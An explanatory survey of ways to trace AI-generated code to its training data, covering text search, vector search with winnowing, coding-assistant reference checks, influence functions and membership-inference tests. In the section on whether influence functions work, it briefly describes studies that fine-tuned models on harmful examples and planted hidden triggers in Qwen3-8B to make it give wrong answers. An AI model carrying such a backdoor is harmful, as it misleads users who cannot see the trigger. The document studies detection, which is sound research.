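*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a model's entire training data for the longest passages of the model's answer that occur there word for word. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a predecessor of OLMo-3, the training data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

It can do so quickly because of a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the data, ordered by the text that starts there. If the data consisted only of the line `probs = weights / total`, the sorted list would be:

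1. `/ total`
2. `= weights / total`
3. `probs = weights / total`
4. `total`
5. `weights / total`

Suppose a model wrote `weights / n`, which belongs between the fourth and fifth entries in alphabetical order. One of these two neighbors must share the longest beginning with it, because alphabetical order groups entries that begin the same way. Here it is the fifth, and the match is `weights /`. The program finds the right place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 halvings even for 4.6 trillion entries.

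OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the answer at once and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases, so it multiplies the training-data frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. For a 450-token answer, it keeps 23 matches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, the search averaged about 4.5 seconds per answer.

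The design suits prose better than code. A match cannot continue past a period or a line break, so in code it covers one line at most.

Renamed variables are a bigger problem for any search of this kind. Take these two lines from the Boltzmann example:

```python
total = weights.sum()
probs = weights / total
```

If a model writes `scores` instead of `weights`, an exact search finds only `total =`, `.sum()`, `probs =` and `/ total`, which all occur in many unrelated files. A longer passage uses the renamed variable more often, so the match breaks into more pieces. Winnowing handles renaming better because it counts all the matching pieces together and doesn't require one unbroken match.

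### Vector search followed by winnowing

Gurioli and colleagues built HybridSourceTracker to combine the accuracy of winnowing with a faster search. A neural network with 300 million parameters converts each snippet in the collection into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained this network on pairs of a 60-token fragment and the full snippet it came from, so that the two would get similar vectors and unrelated snippets would get different ones. They renamed variables in half the fragments to make the network less sensitive to names.

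When a user submits a fragment, the system computes its vector and searches the collection for the closest ones. The stored vectors are linked to their neighbors, and the search follows these links to ever closer vectors instead of comparing the fragment with every snippet. Search time therefore grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. The system retrieves 100 candidates this way and then ranks them with winnowing.

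Gurioli and colleagues measured success with the mean reciprocal rank. For each query $i$ in a set $Q$, one takes the position of the correct source in the list of results and divides 1 by it:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

A search scores 1 if it ranks the source first, ½ if second, 0.1 if tenth and 0 if it doesn't find the source. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. For three searches that score 1, ½ and 0, it is 50%.

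The main test searched 100,000 snippets from The Stack v2, a public collection of code that also served to train StarCoder2. The scores are percentages:

| Length of fragment | Average lines of code | Vector search alone | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
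| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

No method can reliably find the source of a line and a half of code. At this length HybridSourceTracker does worse than winnowing alone, because its vector search often fails to include the source among its 100 candidates and winnowing can only reorder those candidates. From 60 tokens on, HybridSourceTracker does better than either vector search or winnowing alone. The near-perfect scores at 480 tokens are less impressive because 59% of those fragments contained the entire source snippet.

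The comparison with OLMoTrace may be unfair. Gurioli and colleagues describe its queries as renamed fragments, but they renamed only half of the queries for the other methods. If half of OLMoTrace's queries had also been unaltered, and it had ranked the correct source first for all of those, it would have averaged about 70% at 30 tokens, level with HybridSourceTracker. At 60 tokens it would have averaged at most 72%, still well behind.

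A more serious limitation is that no language model wrote any of the test code. The researchers cut the fragments from snippets in the collection. To imitate a model's changes, they took each word that had more than three letters and occurred more than twice in the fragment, and gave it a 20% chance of becoming a random string of four digits and four letters. When they raised the chance to 60%, HybridSourceTracker's average score across all lengths fell only from 71.8% to 68.6%. But a real model may rename everything, reorder statements or merge two sources.

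Every test fragment also had a correct source in the collection, so the test does not measure how often HybridSourceTracker would name a source for code that has none. Generated code might not have a source there, and the system would still return a ranked list. The researchers tested accuracy on at most 100,000 snippets, and their claim that the method suits billions rests on extrapolated search times.

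### Reference checks in coding products

Several coding assistants already compare their output with public code. GitHub Copilot's check began as a filter. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it could block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces. Copilot can now show the matches instead. According to GitHub's current documentation, it compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index does not cover private repositories or code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it every few months.

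Copilot shows the user the addresses of the matching files and any licenses GitHub has found for them. For suggestions made while a programmer types, Copilot logs this information only if the programmer accepts the suggestion unchanged. In the chat window, a link under the answer leads to the matches. When Copilot works as an independent agent, the references appear in its session log.

A threshold of 150 characters excludes a lot of code that a reader might want to trace. For example, the four-line version of the Boltzmann rule given earlier has 94 characters without spaces, so Copilot would probably report a match only if the surrounding code also matched the same public file.

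Matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions, according to GitHub's documentation. The rate depends heavily on the circumstances. According to ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*, GitHub said in 2023 that it almost never saw a match within an existing application, in contrast to empty or nearly empty files. An agent that builds a new program in an empty folder is closer to the second case. In that situation, Ding and colleagues found that Fable 5 shared more than half of its text with the original in 30 of 186 programs.

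Amazon documents similar checks for its assistants Amazon Q Developer (in AWS's *Using code references*) and Kiro (in *Code references*). Google Cloud describes one for its Gemini products, and Tabnine, which sells coding assistants to businesses, has one for its command-line tool.

| Product | Code it searches | Length of match | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | All public repositories on GitHub | About 150 characters | File addresses and licenses, or nothing if the user blocks matches |
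| Amazon Q Developer | Publicly available code | Not given | A log of references, on by default in most editors |
| Kiro | Publicly available code | Not given | A log of references, off by default |
| Gemini in Google Cloud | Web pages and existing code | Quotation "at length" | A citation, sometimes with a license |
| Tabnine | Public code on GitHub | Small windows | A credit for code under permissive licenses; Tabnine withholds other matches |

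Tabnine's method resembles winnowing. It splits the output into small windows, hashes them and looks the hashes up in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there. According to Tabnine's *Provenance and Attribution*, the check works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. This is possible because it needs only the generated text and a collection of public code. For the same reason, a match cannot show that the matched file was in the model's training data.

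A check for similar code cannot establish that an assistant used a particular source, but Amazon describes the references for both assistants as information about the source that the assistant "used to generate a recommendation".

An outdated index can also give false reassurance. Microsoft offers developers a service that checks generated code against GitHub, but warns that its index only includes code up to April 6, 2023. If a model copied a routine first published in 2024, the service would not flag it.

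### Common code and coincidence

To test whether Copilot's references work, GitHub suggests asking it for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. GitHub's sample log lists two repositories that contain the resulting code, one with a GPL license and one with no license that GitHub could identify. The log contains no evidence that one is a more likely source than the other.

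Generated code that matches known code is generally hard to trace to one source because models most often reproduce passages that have many copies in their training data. A search is therefore most likely to find a match when many files could be the source. A rare passage would point much more clearly to one file, but a model is less likely to reproduce it.

Meeus and colleagues compared earlier and later models, which gives an idea of how often a match is misleading. One of their sources was CraneCode, a collection of cleaned-up and rewritten Python. After training on it, OLMo-3-32B produced near copies of 1.6% of the sampled functions. The version from before this training already produced near copies of 1.2%, and only 0.5% of the functions were nearly copied after the training but not before. So for roughly two thirds of the near copies, anyone who found the match in CraneCode would be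 wrong to conclude that the model needed CraneCode to write the function. The model may have learned similar code from another source earlier, or the function may have been easy to predict from its opening lines.

HybridSourceTracker's errors illustrate the same risk. When it ranked the wrong snippet first, Gurioli and colleagues had a language model rate the resemblance between the fragment and that snippet from 1 to 5. For 480-token fragments, the average was 2.6, compared with 4.9 for fragments and their true sources. They take the moderate ratings to suggest that the wrong snippets may have influenced the generation, but this test involved no generation. Each fragment came from a known snippet other than the one ranked first, so the ratings show that code can look somewhat like a file it didn't come from.

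### The same logic in different words

Gurioli and colleagues excluded Type 3 and Type 4 clones from their test because the statements in these clones have changed. Such a fragment may be a reworking of one source or a generalization from many, so there is no single correct answer to score against.

Meeus and colleagues looked for such cases by running the code. For each function, an AI coding agent set up whatever the function needed, wrote about ten inputs, and ran both the original and the model's version on them. It compared the return values, error messages, changes to files and other effects. The researchers treated two functions as equivalent if their results matched in at least 80% of the runs.

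In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. Given only the function's opening, OLMo-3-32B wrote a version with a completely different structure that gave the same result in 80% of runs. Its BLEU score was only 0.26, so a search for similar text would have missed it. The earlier version of the model, not yet trained on this code, wrote unrelated logic that never gave the right result. Nobody could guess such values from the function's opening, so this is strong evidence that the later training supplied them.

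For OLMo-3-32B, only the later version behaved equivalently to the original, with dissimilar text, in 1.0 to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the language and collection. Text comparison missed 92% of the functions identified by running the code, and 67% of the functions with similar text did not behave the same, often because the similarity lay in comments or routine code. A text match is therefore poor evidence that two programs use the same algorithm.

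A function's behavior is even harder to trace to a single document than its text. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behavior but not in wording had an average of 83 close matches in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with about 14 for other functions. The model may well have learned the logic from the whole group.

Running code is also slow, at two to five minutes per function, and it requires a specific original to compare with. Meeus and colleagues had one because they started from a training function and asked whether the model had reproduced it, but a user who has only the generated code would have to run it against every plausible file. It is faster to have a language model read the two functions and judge whether they are equivalent. The best model tested identified 68% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 1% of the others. Only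 about 2% of the test pairs were equivalent, so among 10,000 such pairs it would correctly accept 134 and wrongly accept 98.

All of these methods work best on models such as OLMo and StarCoder2, whose training data anybody can search. Most leading companies keep their training data secret. A search of public code may find files that their models were not trained on. It will also miss books, private code and anything else outside the index, so finding no match is weak evidence that the code is original.

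OLMoTrace searches the complete training data, but Liu and colleagues still warn users not to interpret the documents it retrieves as causes of the answer. Meeus and colleagues' comparison comes closer to testing for a cause. However, their later model had trained on much more than the functions they tested, so some of what looks like memorization may be a general improvement at programming.

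## Estimating which training documents shaped the code

A text match doesn't show whether a document affected the model, so researchers also try to estimate influence, which is how much the model's output would change if a document were removed from the training data or given more weight in training.

### Removing a document and retraining

Ideally, OpenAI would test whether Asadi and Littman's paper shaped o1's Boltzmann lines by training o1 again on everything except that paper and comparing the probabilities that the old and new models give to those lines. If a line's probability fell from 20% to 5%, the paper mattered a great deal. Probabilities are a better measure than finished programs, since o1 writes a different program on each run anyway.

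Training is also partly random, so a careful comparison would need several runs with the paper and several without. Those runs would test only one document, and a large model's training data contain billions, so testing them all would take billions of training runs.

Even with unlimited computing power, the experiment could mislead. If the training data contain two copies of a tutorial, removing only one may change almost nothing, so each copy's measured influence may be near zero even though removing both would change a lot.

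### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the result of this experiment without any retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a document $z$ is

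$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters of the finished model. The last term, $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$, lists how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error on the document. A training step uses the same list, which determines the direction in which the document pushes the parameters.

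How far the parameters move depends on the rest of the training data. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average error over all documents curves as the parameters change. The same push from one document moves the parameters a long way where the error is nearly flat, but not far where it curves sharply, because even a small move there would make the model much worse on other documents. Multiplying the push by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, gives the estimated move.

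The function $f$ is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of a generated line. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ converts the change in the parameters into a change in $f$. Each of the $N$ documents has a weight of $1/N$ in the average error, so the researcher estimates the effect of removing one by multiplying its influence by $-1/N$.

### A model with one parameter

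Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and always predicts $\theta$. Its training data are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its error on a number $x$ is $(x-\theta)^2$. The average error is lowest when $\theta$ is 5, the mean of the data.

To estimate what removing the 8 does to the model, let $f$ be $\theta$ itself, so that $\nabla f = 1$. The gradient of the error on 8 is $-2(8-5) = -6$, and the average error has a constant curvature of $H = 2$. This gives

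$$\mathcal{I}(8) = -1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-6) = 3, \qquad 3 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = -0.75$$

The formula predicts that the parameter will fall by 0.75. In fact the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, so it falls by 1. The same calculation for the other numbers gives:

| Number removed | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 4 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 6 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
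| 8 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

The ranking is right, but every prediction is a quarter too small. If the 8 has extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameter is $(5+8\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. The formula approximates this curve with its tangent line at $\epsilon = 0$, and the two already differ at $\epsilon = -1/4$. With 1,000 numbers, the step would be much smaller and the prediction would be off by only 0.1%.

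Influence also depends on the choice of $f$. If $f$ measured how well the model predicts the number 7, removing the 8 would make that prediction worse and removing the 2 would make it better. A document can therefore have positive influence on one output and negative influence on another.

### What changes at billions of parameters

The straight-line error from the toy case hardly matters for a language model because its training data are so large. But the model's size is a problem, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert.

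Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between the model's layers, so each layer has its own matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, and its matrix would still have a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this matrix with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the error signals at its outputs vary together. Multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other (a Kronecker product) would produce the trillion entries, but EK-FAC never has to write them out. This shortcut treats the inputs and the error signals as independent, which is not exactly true. The eigenvalue correction corrects part of the resulting inaccuracy by measuring the curvature again along a million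 directions that the two matrices define.

The researchers also left out the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They calculated influence only through the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the parameters.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many different sets would do about equally well. Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant, known as damping, to keep the inverse stable. With these changes, the method predicts how the finished model would shift if someone adjusted it to fit one document slightly better while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to where they are. It no longer predicts the result of retraining from scratch. EK-FAC estimated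 this shift about as accurately as an older and far slower method, but the researchers did not test how well the shift reflects a full training run.

The calculation remains expensive because, although the curvature needs fitting only once per model, the computer must calculate a gradient for every document it considers. Doing this for the entire training data costs about as much as pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. Grosse and colleagues put that cost in the millions of dollars for models of 2023. They reduced it in two ways. For some queries, they considered only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which brings back the weakness of text search. For others, they took a large sample of the data and handled many queries together, so they had to calculate each document's gradient only once.

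The results changed with model size. For a query about a binary search program, a highly ranked passage for the 810-million-parameter model only repeated the letters A, B and C, while the third-ranked passage for the 52-billion-parameter model was a binary search in Java. In general, the larger models drew on passages that were related in meaning but shared little wording. Influence was spread over many passages, which the researchers took as a sign that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a handful of them.

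### Facts and procedures

The most relevant evidence for algorithms comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They investigated whether a model solves a mathematical problem by retrieving an answer it has seen or by applying a method it has learned. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, which were trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from this data, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

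Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model had to do two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and find the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had to answer the same slope questions and solve linear equations. The researchers chose tasks that the model solved at least 80% of the time. They then used EK-FAC to rank all 5 million documents by their influence on the probability of each answer, including the written steps, and searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

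| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Different documents that supplied these methods | 18 | 8 |

The 7.4% represents only two answers found, which would be 5% of 40 questions, and the steps of each answer came from separate documents. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened), which may explain why their answers were found less often.

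Some of the missing answers were in the sample. A search of part of it found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500. These documents were in the models' training data but had little influence.

Ruis and colleagues also calculated, for every pair of questions, how closely the influence scores of the 5 million documents agreed. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems that used different numbers. This kind of agreement appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task, and was strongest for slopes in the larger model. Most factual questions showed no such agreement. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, although some of the agreement seemed to come from the way the steps were laid out on the page.

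Code had a strong effect on mathematical reasoning, but it didn't always help. One of the influential documents for the slope questions was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line. Pages from StackExchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, were about ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the training data, and other sources of code were about twice as common. The same sources were also overrepresented at the bottom, among the documents that made the correct steps less likely.

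### What this suggests for algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure, so a model may learn it the way the Command R models seem to have learned to calculate slopes, from many documents that apply the same method to different cases. Each document may contribute only a little. Suppose 1,000 tutorials, papers and programs each raise the logarithm of a Boltzmann line's probability by 0.005, and the line now has a probability of 50%. Removing one of them would lower this to 49.75%. If the effects simply added up, removing all of them would lower it to about 0.3%. No single document could then reasonably be named as the line's source, even though the line depends heavily on the group.

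This is an inference, since Ruis and colleagues tested arithmetic and algebra, not code writing. They also examined only a sample of the training data and left out fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further to follow instructions. As an alternative explanation, they suggest that the documents that matter most for reasoning may be so rare that the sample missed them. They consider this unlikely because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant, the correlations were strong and simple subtraction is a common subject.

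That last reason is less convincing for specialized algorithms. Boltzmann exploration appears in many textbooks and libraries, so the influence on a model's code for it is probably spread across many documents. Asadi and Littman's mellowmax appears in far fewer places, so if a model used it correctly, a few documents might account for most of the influence, as with an obscure fact.

Work on code models supports the idea that a training sample's influence depends on the task and the stage of training. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code. They scored a training sample by taking a single training step on it and measuring how the model's error on a set of programming tasks changed. This avoids the Hessian, but the score describes the model at only one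 moment of training. Training on high-scoring samples improved the model's results on practical tests. Different samples scored well for different kinds of programming, and the set of high-scoring samples changed during training, settling only in the later stages. A method applied only to the finished model may therefore give a low score to a file that was useful early in training.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Examples from the same field as the question had the most influence, but mathematics also contributed to code, and vice versa. The scores in both studies show which data make a model better at programming in general, but neither study traced an individual generated program to its sources.

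### The dispute over validity

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that these functions mostly do not work. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, which was enough to make the models comply with harmful requests. They then tested whether influence functions would identify the harmful examples as the cause.

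When half the training examples were harmful, the influence methods did well. When only 8% were, the best influence method picked a harmful example 7.3% of the time for Llama 2, no better than chance. A much simpler method, which compares the model's activations for two texts, picked one 97.7% of the time. When the fine-tuned model gave instructions for insider trading, one influence method traced them to an example about recycling paper. Influence functions also did worse than the simple method in most tests of matching answers to examples of the same type, and in finding the examples that had planted a hidden trigger.

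Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that damping can overwhelm the Hessian, so that the correction for curvature does almost nothing. By their own formula, though, this happens only if the curvature is small compared with the damping. The second is that gradients become unreliable as training converges. The third and most fundamental is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, but only the harmful examples made it dangerous. This objection is weaker than it looks, because two fine-tuning runs can move the parameters equally far in different directions, and the influence formula uses the direction of the move to estimate its effect on $f$.

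Their experiments also differ from the work on pretraining because they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters and did not use EK-FAC. Ruis and colleagues ran a removal test with EK-FAC on another fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters. When they removed the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or those with the most similar gradients. This is direct evidence that the scores can identify examples that affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning.

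Three of the four critics have since changed their explanation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that methods often disagree because they answer different questions. A researcher has to decide which behavior to measure, how to change a training example's role in training, and what to assume about how the model responds. Most researchers measure the average error over the whole answer, often without checking whether it captures what they want to explain.

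To show the difference, they planted examples that taught Qwen3-8B, an open model, to give wrong answers to science questions when a trigger appeared in a certain context. They then tried to find those examples with TracIn, which adds up the similarity of gradients at several points in training. They scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ordering gets about 0.1. TracIn scored 0.48 when it measured the whole response and 0.87 when it measured only the token that gave the answer. Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples under the narrower measure cut the trigger's success rate from about 81% to about 5%. But no single measure was best for every method or task.

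For o1's SARSA program, this suggests measuring the probability of the Boltzmann lines, or how much more probable they are than an epsilon-greedy version, rather than the probability of the whole program. Most of the program is ordinary Python and standard SARSA, so the documents behind those parts would dominate a ranking based on the whole program.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) came closest to the ideal experiment in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, they knew that the removed sentences were responsible, and they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

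The methods succeeded on average, but their success rate varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences showed the right pattern. For words like "himself", the share was at most 30%, although a plain keyword search worked perfectly. For facts, it was at most 35% with a mixed collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia test, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent method, and comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the weakest. So correcting for curvature with the Hessian made a difference here, contrary to what the 2024 experiments suggested.

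Retraining the model without the sentences behind the Wikipedia facts lowered its accuracy on those facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could often still choose the right answer from other evidence, so even a fact may have no identifiable source. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their models are far smaller than current ones. Still, their findings fit the other evidence that influence functions are reasonably good at finding the kind of document that matters but much less reliable at identifying a particular one.

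### Fabricated articles

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses "corroborative attribution" for finding documents that support an output and "contributive attribution" for finding documents that shaped it.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) brought the two close together by using invented facts, as Khalifa and colleagues had done. The researchers used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and ideas that don't exist, and trained nine open models on them. If one of these models answered a question about an invented person correctly, the answer almost certainly came from the article or from one of its rewritten versions, which were also in the training data.

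The task was to find the article from the model's answer. To make this harder, the researchers added decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but dropped or changed the facts needed for the answer. They also disguised the questions. They compared eleven existing text-search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text search with the model's activations, and ScoringModel is a small neural network that they trained on answers whose source they knew. The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct document was among the top ten:

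| Form of the question | Best existing search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel is clearly better than text search, but it had unusual advantages. It learned from thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for a commercial model, and it searched a few thousand articles and their variants instead of billions of documents. The low scores for indirect questions are the most relevant to code. The prompt given to o1 was also indirect in a sense, since it never mentioned Boltzmann exploration.

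The experiment did not test influence functions or generated code. It also can't show which version of an article the model learned from, because rewritten versions counted as correct. The researchers warn that a high rank is evidence of support but does not prove that the document caused the answer.

### What the estimates are good for

In a November 2026 position paper, Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should mainly help developers decide what to train on next. They want it to identify general properties of useful documents, which developers could then look for in new data. A list of influential documents isn't enough, because a model may have nothing more to learn from the documents that shaped it. They report no new experiments and accept that their proposal fails if cheaper ways of choosing data work as well for the same total cost.

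A ranking of influential documents can be of little practical use. In their main example, Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small model produce toxic text. Dropping the highest-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by a third but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers singled out about 2% of the tokens and penalized them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. This suggests that a whole file may be too coarse a unit for tracing code, since a repository could contribute one formula to a generated program while the rest of its contents had no effect.

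Matlin and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from a plausible ranking. If the top documents for a SARSA program all discussed Boltzmann exploration, their scores could come from that shared subject, the obvious explanation, or from shared variable names or page layout. Distinguishing these explanations would require a further test, such as training without those documents.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

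Influence functions need the model's parameters, which most leading companies keep secret. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what an outsider can do without the parameters. Their main solution is for the outsider to train a proxy model on the same data and examine it in place of the original.

This worked well when the proxy had the same general architecture as the original, even if its size was different. It failed when the architectures differed, even if the researchers trained the proxy to imitate the original's outputs. Untrained models still gave somewhat informative scores, which suggests that these methods partly measure a similarity between texts that doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

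Xing and colleagues had less success with a small substitute model. They trained it to predict their code model's influence scores, but its predictions were often wrong and led them to choose worse training data. This result is a reason for caution about using small substitutes for code models, although predicting scores from a document's text is a different task from calculating them on a proxy model.

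Zhang and colleagues assume in all their experiments that the outsider has the complete training data. They justify this partly by citing new transparency laws, but their main example, the European Union's AI Act, requires only a summary of the data. Outsiders have neither o1's parameters nor its training data, so they have no list of documents to rank. They can still ask whether a particular file was in the training data.

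## Testing whether a file was in undisclosed training data

Even when a model's training data is secret, users who suspect that it includes a certain file can give the model that file and look for signs that the model was trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference. A file from the training data is a member, and a false alarm is a non-member that the test mistakes for a member.

The simplest test uses the probabilities that the model gives to the file's tokens. Training makes the tokens of every member more probable, so a member should surprise the model less than a similar non-member. The average surprise over a file's $N$ tokens is

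$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The tester calls a file a member of the training data if $s$ is below some threshold. But code can be unsurprising for other reasons. For example, any model trained on Python assigns a high probability to `in` after `for i`, whether or not the file was in its training data.

### TraWiC

*Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) describes TraWiC, which hides parts of a file and checks whether the model can restore them. TraWiC extracts the names of variables, functions and classes, as well as text strings, comments and docstrings (descriptions at the start of a function or class). It removes one of these at a time and asks the model to fill the gap, given the surrounding code. Names must match the original exactly, but a close match is enough for strings, comments and docstrings.

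This gives six success rates for each file, one for each kind of element. A classifier trained on files known to be in or out of the training data uses these rates to decide whether the file was included. Almost any model could restore the variable name `temperature` in a SARSA program. Restoring a comment like `# Ana's fix for the Lisbon map` would be much stronger evidence, since nobody could guess it.

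The main test used SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its developers published their data and their rules for cleaning it, so Majdinasab and colleagues could work out which files it had trained on. They used 9,409 Python files, of which 1,866 were not in the training data. At its best setting, TraWiC detected 89.1% of the files that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 28.4% of those that were not. According to the abstract, TraWiC detects 83.87% of the training code, but that figure is the overall accuracy. The published results imply that about 70% of the files in the final test were in the training data, so labeling every file as training data would have been about 70% accurate.

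Even this result may not be entirely due to memorization. SantaCoder's developers had removed files with very few or very many comments, and TraWiC counts the comments a model restores. A file without comments scores zero on that measure, so the classifier could learn to recognize the removed files by their style.

The researchers also tested Llama-2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned both on about half of a set of 51 recent repositories and used the rest as non-members. TraWiC detected 84% of the member files for Llama-2 and 88% for Mistral, and wrongly flagged 18% and 15% of the non-member files. This setup avoids the problem with comments but makes detection easier in another way, because the models were trained on the material three times, in the same fill-the-gap format that TraWiC uses. Ordinary training may include a file only once.

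### SynPrune

SynPrune, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, uses token probabilities but ignores tokens that the rules of Python make predictable. The researchers drew up 47 such rules from the language's official reference. For example, an opening bracket needs a closing one, and the first line of a loop ends with a colon. In their test code, these rules removed 38.4% of the tokens. SynPrune then averages the surprise over the set $R$ of remaining tokens:

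$$s_R(x) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

They tested the method on four open models with 2.7 to 6 billion parameters: Pythia, GPT-Neo, StableLM-Alpha and GPT-J. All four had been trained on the Pile, a public collection from 2021. The test used 1,000 functions from the Pile as known training data and another 1,000 from GitHub repositories created after January 1, 2024.

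The usual measure for such tests is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a test rates a random file from the training data as more likely to have been in that data than a random file from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. SynPrune scored between 0.59 and 0.63, while four older tests scored between 0.32 and 0.52.

The older tests' scores are suspicious because reversing the answers of a test that does worse than chance makes it do better than chance. One of these tests, zlib, adjusts the surprise for how well the text compresses. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a reversed zlib test would have scored 0.64 to 0.68, better than SynPrune on all four models.

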